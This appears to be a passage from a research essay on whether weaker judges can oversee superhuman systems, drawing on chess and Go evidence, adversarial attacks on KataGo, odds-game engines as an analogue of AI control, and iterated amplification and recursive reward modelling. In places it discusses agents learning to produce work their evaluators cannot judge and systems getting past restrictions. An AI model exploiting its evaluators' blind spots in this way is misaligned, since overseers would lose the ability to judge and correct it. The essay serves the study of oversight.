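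These players were choosing their own moves, not judging someone else's, so the data are only indirect evidence about evaluators. But if judging a move takes much the same skill as finding one, the capability gap is a poor guide to whether a particular verdict is right. A weak judge may be more reliable in an easy position than a strong judge in a hard one. Someone organising oversight could therefore send hard cases to better judges or give the judges machine help with them. An agent could also benefit if it learned to produce work that its evaluator finds hard to judge.

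Anderson and colleagues also found a few common positions in which stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they show, the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. Bricman's argument places all judges on a single scale, and these exceptions count against doing so.

### Moves and lines that people cannot follow

In the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised Lee and the expert commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo's play seemed to violate long-standing Go traditions, and the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make this move. Go players still discuss move 37 as an example of superhuman knowledge. The commentators' surprise didn't affect the game because AlphaGo didn't need their approval, but an evaluator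 who had to approve each move in advance could easily have rejected this one.

Experts can also recognise strong play but misjudge its source. Garry Kasparov was so astonished by how patiently Deep Blue built its advantage in the second game of their 1997 match that he accused IBM of cheating. He maintained the charge for nearly 20 years.

An engine's verdict may also be correct but of little use to the person who receives it. When an engine puts White half a pawn ahead, it assumes that both sides will follow the best line it has found. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard these lines are for people to find. If the best move is better than the second best by a gap of Δ, he takes a player's chance of choosing it to be

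p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)).

Here Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can readily notice. Barthelemy sets it at a full pawn for beginners, half a pawn for intermediate players and a tenth of a pawn for experts. The chance of finding the whole line is the product of the chances for each half-move. The entropy of the line, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that product.

In a line of eight half-moves where the best move is always half a pawn better than the second best, a beginner has about a 2% chance of finding every move, an intermediate player 8% and an expert 95%. The corresponding entropies are about 5.5, 3.6 and 0.1 bits. Barthelemy treats four bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely possibilities, as about the most people can manage. In roughly 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the average entropy for beginners was between six and seven bits throughout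 the game. For experts it was often below four, except in balanced positions. About 64% of the positions were within one pawn of equality.

The study's figures come from applying assumed values of Δ₀ to top players' games, and no beginners took part. The formula considers only two moves at each turn and measures whether a player could find the line unaided. An evaluator who is shown the line only needs to understand why each move is best, which may be easier, especially with a good explanation.

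### Explanations in words

Language models can write such explanations, but not reliably. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had six models explain 325 moves to an imaginary intermediate player. They split each commentary into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop", and had another language model check them with chess tools. When the models wrote without tools, the share of false claims ranged from 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.5% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Giving GPT-5.4 an engine and other tools cut its rate from 22.0% to 9.2%.

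Tools made a bigger difference to whether the commentary recognised bad moves. Of 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but its score implies that only about five of those were bad. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad ones. This shows that the model could repeat an engine's verdict, but it doesn't show that the model had become a better judge of chess. Its explanations still covered only 44% of the ideas that expert annotators considered important, about the same as without tools.

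An automated judge also missed fluent mistakes. Hebbar and colleagues ran 500 commentaries through both their tool-based checker and an earlier system, in which a language model grades commentary with the help of engine analysis and human reference texts. In 264 of the commentaries, at least half of the checkable claims were false according to the checker, yet the earlier system rated 40% of these as highly relevant.

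The tool-based checker also makes mistakes. It failed to identify 21% of the 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as false, and 48% when it worked without its tools. Pairs of these players agreed on 73% to 91% of claims. A weak evaluator who relies on written explanations of a superhuman engine's moves therefore has to allow for errors in the explanation even when the engine is right. The evaluator can easily check claims about where the pieces stand by looking at the board, but checking that a combination works is much harder.

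### Catching contradictions

A judge who cannot tell whether an evaluation is right can still notice when two evaluations contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues built their tests on this idea. They look for groups of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong.

Their simplest chess test uses forced moves, where a player has only one legal move, for instance when the king is in check and can go to only one square. Playing that move cannot change the outcome under perfect play, so the evaluation should be the same before and after it. The chess engine they tested, Leela Chess Zero, rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, from the point of view of the player to move. Suppose it gives White −0.2 when White has one legal move. After the move it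 is Black's turn, so the engine should give Black 0.2. If it gives Black 0.7 instead, the two ratings disagree by 0.5, and a beginner who can't tell which side is better can still work out that at least one rating is wrong by 0.25 or more.

A second test checks whether the engine's evaluation stays the same after its own recommended move. A third swaps the two sides' positions. The fourth rotates or reflects the board in positions without pawns or castling, where direction makes no difference. Fluri and colleagues ran the fourth test on 200,000 artificial positions and the others on 400,000 positions from recorded games.

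| Test | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate. A deliberate search for failures on the rotation test found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions before answering reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

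Consistent answers can still be wrong. A program that rated every position as equal would pass all four tests and be useless. A failed test doesn't show which of the two answers is mistaken, and the tests miss an error that affects both equally. If developers rewarded an agent for passing, it might learn to make its errors consistent. The tests are more trustworthy for checking a system that has not trained on them.

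Consistency checks can also be used on tasks whose results aren't known. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasts that nobody could yet check, and found frequent inconsistencies.

### Learning from the stronger player

People can also narrow the gap by studying the machine. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, a superhuman program chose its own move in the same position, and the study compared the chances of winning after each. The professionals' moves left them with a chance of winning that was 3.5 percentage points lower on average than the program's moves would have. The median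 difference was only 1.7 points, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the average difference.

AlphaGo's games became available in 2016, but they showed only the moves it had played. From October 2017, open-source programs such as Leela Zero also showed players the estimated chance of winning in any position and how the program would answer any alternative move. Shin and colleagues found that players improved after these programs became available. Seeing AlphaGo's moves alone did not seem to help much.

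By then, players had also had longer to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, so timing alone doesn't establish the cause. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a comparison that makes access to the programs a more convincing explanation. Go players in the Korean Army, who couldn't use the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also describes other research in which the quality of human moves rose by over half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release. The improvement levelled off at two points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

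That is a real gain for people who were already experts, but the plateau fits Bricman's claim that human evaluators cannot keep improving as fast as they might need to. DeepMind had taken only months to get from AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero, which was about 360 Elo points stronger.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people chess concepts found only in AlphaZero's network. They extracted the concepts and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives move 37 as an example of the kind of knowledge Schut and colleagues hope to pass on. They conclude that AlphaZero's network may contain knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn. Four players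 are a small group, and solving positions chosen to illustrate a concept is a narrower skill than judging the engine's play in general. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports that examples of people adopting strategies discovered by machines remain rare outside games.

Understanding the reasons for a program's moves is more useful to an evaluator than knowing which moves it would choose. Human Go moves have matched those of AlphaGo-like programs much more often since 2017, and some of that may be copying. A judge who merely copies the agent's choices will share its mistakes and approve of them, like the imaginary player who always chose Crafty's top move. The programs in these studies were at least trained to win games, not to gain the approval of the people learning from them.

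## Cases where weaker players beat superhuman ones

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a Go program that loses to amateurs but beats a program that outplays professionals. This would be impossible if capability had a single order, as Bricman assumed.

### The attack on KataGo

Their target was KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaZero, it learned by self-play, and its neural network both suggests moves and evaluates positions. Each position its search examines is called a visit. Wang and colleagues attacked a version that, without search, played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. They estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than any human.

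To find a weakness, the researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against an early, weak version and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's internal workings.

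The adversary first learned to make KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules used for computer play. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search. When Wang and colleagues prevented these early passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the training against the repaired version and found a more serious weakness.

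A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring because its network misjudges the danger. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

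| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits per move and gained nothing from using more.

### A cycle instead of a ranking

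The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, though the team doubts that better predictions would have let it win. Other novices also beat a copy that the team put online for a month.

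So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. No set of Elo ratings fits these results. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo puts it about 620 points above KataGo, which is far above the amateurs who beat the adversary.

Wang and colleagues contrast this with an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. The cycle doesn't refute that argument for strong all-round players, because the adversary isn't one. A single ranking may work well among such players but fail when one player has trained on another's particular faults. Bricman's agent is in a similar position to the adversary because it trains on its evaluator's scores.

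Self-play probably helps explain why the weakness survived. A program that misjudges rings plays against a copy that misjudges them too, so neither learns to exploit or correct the error. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) says that it is easy to tell human novices how to defend against the attack.

### A human learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He played 15 games on the Go server KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest bot on the server at the time, and won 14. He lost the other game because the bot had enough points elsewhere to win even after he captured the ring. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a top human would be virtually certain to beat any opponent.

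Pelrine had no computer assistance during these games, but he had needed it beforehand to discover the method, so his success is a case of a human with machine help. KataGo came out in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness in years of use by professionals and enthusiasts. Their program found it using about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

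The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and it won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Pelrine, the human player, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Nine games is a small sample and the conditions may have differed, but he seems to have understood the attack well enough to adapt it to an opponent the adversary rarely beat. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

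### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo began training against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, using about half as much compute as the original attack. After that, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and seven of 40 at 100,000.

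Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had run for longer and included more kinds of ring. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

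They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
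| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Pelrine repeated this attack against KataGo with a single visit per move, but when KataGo searches more, the attack requires precision that people find hard to learn.

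These comparisons depend heavily on the amount of search. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported similar failure rates for the three defences (91%, 81% and 78%), but the first two are for programs using 512 visits and the third is for one using 65,536. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games against the arms-race defence at 512 visits won hardly any at 4,096, so that defence helped. It still lost 42% of games at 65,536 visits to the last adversary from the arms race itself.

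In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to withstand them. But the defences didn't work against variants of the attack that look almost the same to a person. The new adversary that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding that many would require methods that use less computing.

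These tests cover KataGo only up to May 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a December 2025 thesis, describes a faster way to search for a system's weak points without training an opponent. It also restates the original finding, but that doesn't show whether current Go programs are still vulnerable. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

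### Material odds in chess

Chess players have long evened up unequal games by giving the weaker side odds, meaning the stronger player starts with a piece missing. The handicap at which the two sides score equally measures the capability gap. This measure avoids the problem of comparing ratings from separate pools, because a human and an engine play each other directly.

In 2023 the blogger titotal, who estimated his FIDE rating at about 1100, described in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* how he played Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed, at the highest strength offered on Lichess. He lost only one game in ten when Stockfish had no queen, and won two of four when it had no bishops. When it was missing a rook, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. When it was missing only a knight, he lost every game. He avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces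 whenever possible, which left Stockfish with too little material to set traps.

titotal concluded that a sufficient advantage in resources can defeat any advantage in intelligence, and that people who treat defeat by a smarter opponent as certain overlook this. He was careful to add that the experiment says little about how large an advantage people would need outside chess.

However, a handicap is worth more Elo points when the players are stronger. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, puts a knight at around 1,000 points when the weaker player is about international master level, perhaps 600 when an 1800 player faces a 2400 player, and about 50 among average eight-year-olds. Weak players lose pieces so often that starting with an extra one has little effect on the result.

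### Engines trained to play at a disadvantage

Stockfish was a poor opponent for measuring how large a handicap a superhuman player can overcome. It normally chooses moves by how well they hold up against good replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses to good replies, so this method does little to favor the moves that a person is likely to answer badly.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the trade-off between being unexploitable and exploiting an opponent. Choosing each option at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but it wins nothing extra against an opponent who plays rock too often. Playing paper does better against that opponent, but it can be exploited in turn. An engine that starts far behind has little to lose by taking the same risk.

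The Leela Chess Zero project has built engines for odds games, in which the engine starts with missing pieces. Its *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a network adapted for these games, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that the training used a model of how people in general play. The engines also avoid even exchanges, the simplification that had worked so well for titotal. He had suggested that a grandmaster might do better than an engine at rook odds by choosing traps that suit a human opponent, and these engines learned to do something close to that.

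*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) gives the results of Leela's three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) adds results against other top grandmasters and from a slower event with prize money. The table combines these with the 2024 match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

| Leela's missing material | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's share of points |
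|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman, 18 games | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Knight | Nakamura, 16 points at stake | Blitz | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura, 14 games | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Rook | World top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714, 59 games | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166, 31 games | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 71% |
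| Two knights | Jerusalem players, 5 games | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 50% |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | 50% |

At queen odds in blitz, a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even against an engine prepared for odds play. titotal, rated about 1100, had won nearly every game with the same advantage over Stockfish, which nobody had prepared for the task. His experiment therefore badly underestimated what an engine could do without a queen. A test of an AI system's ability to get past restrictions could make the same error if nobody has prepared the system for that task.

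The broader claim that a player with enough extra material can beat any engine still holds. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without one knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was over 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. He lost more than he won on his first day and said that earlier practice against the queen-odds engine had helped.

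Extra thinking time also helped the humans a great deal. At rook odds, Leela's results correspond to a rating of 2909 in blitz but 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, where Leela still played at blitz speed. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a human needs a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. Even with an extra rook and 90 minutes on the clock, people had to play almost perfectly to win. Every winner at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's engine-based measure, and some players with 90–92% lost.

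Kaufman runs the odds engines on his own computers and helps to develop them, so the results aren't independent. Casual online games may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or accept a harder handicap, and that many copy Leela's fast pace. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems. However, many of its players were young and probably stronger than their ratings, which would make Leela's result look worse than it was.

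### Why finding errors is not enough

The Go attack is encouraging for human oversight in one respect. A weaker program found an error that experts had missed in years of use, by practicing extensively against a frozen copy, and a person could then understand the error. Developers can give a tester similar access to their own systems.

But the adversary could learn only because the rules of Go correctly determined the winner of each practice game. Most other work has no equally dependable signal to guide a search for errors.

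A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. By the end of the nine-round arms race, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained on. A tester who used only those attacks would have approved it, but a new adversary beat it four times in five.

Knowing one of a player's errors also doesn't make someone a good judge of its other moves. Pelrine could beat KataGo by building a ring, but that skill would do little to help him judge whether an ordinary KataGo move in a position without rings was the best one. A person who relied on KataGo's own estimates could be misled too. During the attack, those estimates would have shown the adversary losing until almost the last moment.

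Odds games are even further from evaluation, because a player with an extra queen can win without identifying any of the engine's mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* discusses them as a small analogue of AI control, which means using AI systems for research while restricting what they can do. It largely agrees with supporters of control that restrictions could contain systems near human level, but expects the plan to fail, partly because people would need enormous amounts of labour to tell good research from research trained to look good.

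## Amplification by breaking questions into parts

Copies of an AI model could do much of the checking that people don't have time for. Iterated amplification organises these copies so that a person stays in charge of the result. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which one person can neither perform nor judge.

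Bricman argued against human evaluators on the grounds that people improve slowly. Under this scheme, the person doesn't have to improve, because the helpers get better with every round.

### How the loop works

Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Each of these questions splits further, for instance into the needs of particular routes or the cost of maintenance. One round of the loop goes like this:

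1. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion. The person can then ask more, taking the earlier answers into account.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to produce that final answer from the question alone.

The first three steps are the amplification, and the last is distillation. At the start the model answers at random, so the person can answer only what they could alone. The model learns those simple answers, which lets the person handle questions that split into simple ones, and so on. The person and the copies together should always be a little better than the model alone, so the model has something to learn from.

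Nobody could do this by hand for every training question, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the answers. This predictor replaces the person in most rounds. It should need far fewer examples than the main model because splitting a question is easier than solving it, but developers have to keep updating it as the copies' answers change.

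The finished model learns only to match the answers, so it doesn't have to split questions. It may find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole.

### What has to hold from one round to the next

The argument for trusting the final model resembles a proof by induction, but some of its steps are uncertain. It starts with a person who answers simple questions acceptably. If the person, working with copies of the current model, gives better answers that are still trustworthy, and training teaches the next model to reproduce them faithfully, then the next model is trustworthy too.

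Christiano and colleagues argue that the improvement can be small. If ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn. But the loop never measures whether the combined answer is better, because the method is meant for questions where nobody can measure that.

Combining trustworthy parts might also produce an untrustworthy whole. A critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of well-meaning workers who each do a small part of a computation that includes Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. None of them understands the method, so none can tell whether the whole system is using it for good or evil. The critique concludes that the scheme needs a narrower assumption than "aligned parts make an aligned system".

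Distillation can go wrong even if the team's answers are good, because a model that matches them on every training question may behave differently on a new one. In the comments on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), a commenter named Ofer said that making this step safe was the hardest part of the approach. Possible remedies include searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and examining its internal workings. Ofer doubted that a training method restricted enough to be safe could compete with an unrestricted one, and gave a 10% chance that building a general AI this way would take at most five times as long. Christiano had given perhaps as much as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents.

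The training questions also have to include the kinds of subquestions that come up when the person breaks a question into parts. Otherwise the person would rely on answers the model never learned to give.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, as a working example of the same loop. Its network guesses the best move and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by the network, which usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. This search is the amplification step. In the distillation step, the network is trained so that its first guess matches the move the search chose. The next search then starts from a better guess and finds stronger moves.

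For example, suppose a weak human chess player has 30 legal replies to the opponent's last move, one of which wins a queen but allows checkmate on the next move. The player can list the legal moves and recognise a checkmate on the board, but relies on a model for everything else. At first, the model only counts pieces.

In the first round, the player asks the model to value the position after each of the 30 replies. The model rates taking the queen as nine pawns ahead, so the player chooses it, which is a blunder. The training questions also include the position after the capture, where it is the opponent's turn. The player goes through the opponent's moves in that position, finds the checkmate and records the position as lost. The developers train the model on both results. In the second round, the player asks about the same 30 replies. The model now rates the capture as a loss, so the player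 picks another move.

Each round extends the look-ahead by one turn. If every position had 30 legal moves and training were perfect, the fourth round would account for 30⁴ = 810,000 lines, although the player would still compare only 30 values at a time.

This works because checkmate is a fact about the board. Without such facts, repeated comparison can make errors worse. Suppose all 30 replies are equally good, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a pawn. The largest of 30 such errors averages about two standard deviations, so the reply that looks best will be overrated by about a pawn, and training will teach the model the inflated value. AlphaGo Zero can correct such errors because it plays games to the end and learns from who won, but a person combining answers about a transit system has no final score to learn from.

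Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Christiano's essay, made the similar point that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players make bad moves, so the program always gets a signal from outside its own estimates. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and said this had partly motivated the 2018 experiments. Amplification has some grounding of its own, because a person answers the simplest questions without help, but this doesn't test the answers to the hardest questions.

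Go also hides the difference between being capable and being aligned with what people want. AlexMennen (2018) observes in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people judge a Go program on a single scale. A Go program's success therefore can't show that a system keeps its aims as it grows stronger. Christiano thought that tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but he hoped that letting a well-intentioned system think for longer might preserve it.

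### Humans consulting HCH

If training copied the team's answers perfectly, each round would add a level of helpers. After one round, the model would answer as the person does alone. After two, it would answer as the person does with help from copies of themselves. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes the limit of this process. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

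The recursion needs a way to stop. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever answers it. The recursion can end if each copy answers what it can and otherwise asks only easier questions. The commenter cousin_it worried that the definition might also allow strange solutions, such as a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when questions can loop back to themselves, and that someone would have to rule out any bad solution.

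The same commenter asked what a limited version could do, with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of work per person. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion people and takes about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, provided the people could pass each other references to longer material. cousin_it was doubtful, since one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus.

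Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Any real version would replace Hugh's copies with a trained predictor and could be no more capable than that predictor. He didn't know whether it would even be as capable. He also thought that a more cautious Hugh would make the system more likely to reflect Hugh's interests but less capable.

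### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which the helpers assist with judging the work instead of producing it. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from human feedback alone, then helps the user evaluate a second agent's work on a harder task. The user's verdicts train a reward model, and the second agent trains to score well on it, then helps evaluate a third.

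In the 2018 form of iterated amplification, the model imitates answers that a person and copies of the model worked out together. In recursive reward modelling, an agent can do something its evaluators would not have thought of, as long as they recognise it as good. Leike and colleagues want to leave room for discoveries like AlphaGo's move 37. However, every level is again a game between an agent and an evaluator, in which training rewards whatever the assisted user overrates. The two schemes can overlap, since Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to use the amplified team's judgements as a reward.

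Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They accept that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but argue that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is easier to check than to write. Choosing one of 30 chess moves is close to answering a yes-or-no question in this respect. Asking for an explanation of the move would help only if the evaluator could check it, and language models' explanations of chess moves contain many false claims.

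### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five computing problems with known answers. In one, the model received a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to find where an item would end up after up to 63 applications of the rule. This question splits easily into smaller ones. To find where an item lands after 12 applications, one can ask where it lands after six, and then where the resulting item lands after six more. The other problems included finding the distance between two points in a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions.

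A hand-written program replaced the person in splitting the questions. The model learned to solve all five problems. Compared with a model trained directly on the correct answers, it had at worst a modest slowdown and used about twice the computation per question. The program had to supply its decisions 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers.

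The method lost some accuracy at every level. The team needed several correct answers from the model to answer one harder question, so it was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on easier ones. The model was also slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. These losses were small enough for the method to work here.

But the splits were correct by design. When the program asked a basic question, such as where a single application of the rule sends an item, it received the true answer rather than the model's guess, so every chain of reasoning ended in a fact. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

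### People judging arguments in pieces

The research organisation Ought (2020) tried splitting questions into parts for human judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with quotations, either directly or through subclaims, and a second expert chose quotations against each step. The judges never saw the whole review. At least four of them looked at each step, without the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step did.

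| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, judged separately | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so the arguments helped. Most of the gain came from showing the judges quotations. Ought reports no significant difference between the last two rows, so the splitting itself may have added nothing. Ought also chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data. Under two other settings, accuracy with subclaims was 59% and 55%.

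Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought examined nine false claims that were accepted under one of the settings and found that missing evidence contributed to eight of them. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad about a film's political statement. The subclaims established only that he was glad the film was spreading despite a ban in China, and he actually wanted people to see its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only in quotations, so they had no way to point out that evidence was missing.

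In late 2018, a team working with Ought ran an earlier experiment that split the work by time. Programmers each spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen it before. The puzzles would have taken one person between 20 and 90 minutes. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. Some needed their whole ten minutes to read what others had left. On one puzzle, 41 people took a turn and none of them fixed a mistake that was in a single line of code. The volunteers had little practice and many puzzles got only a few turns, so this is weak evidence against splitting in general. Volunteers made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem.

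The chess commentary checker that Hebbar and colleagues built in 2026 also checks small claims one at a time. In a small sample, it missed more than twice as many false claims without its chess tools. Splitting was much more useful when each claim could be checked reliably.

### Judgements that don't split

Many true claims were also rejected in Ought's experiment, often because the evidence was spread across the text. A review might describe a film's scenes for two paragraphs and make clear that the critic liked it, without stating this in any one sentence. Ought suggested using larger trees of claims to address this but did not test them.

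Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting doesn't have to be efficient, and that human organisations often do better than individuals. Copies of a model should be easier to organise than people, since they can work one after another and have no office politics. This is a fair answer to the claim that splitting is always wasteful. But iterated amplification has to divide whatever question comes up, while organisations can choose work that divides well. One subquestion that nobody can split or answer may spoil every answer that depends on it. Christiano's essay *Capability amplification* (2019) concludes that the amplification problem "appears to be less tractable than the other research problems" he had outlined.

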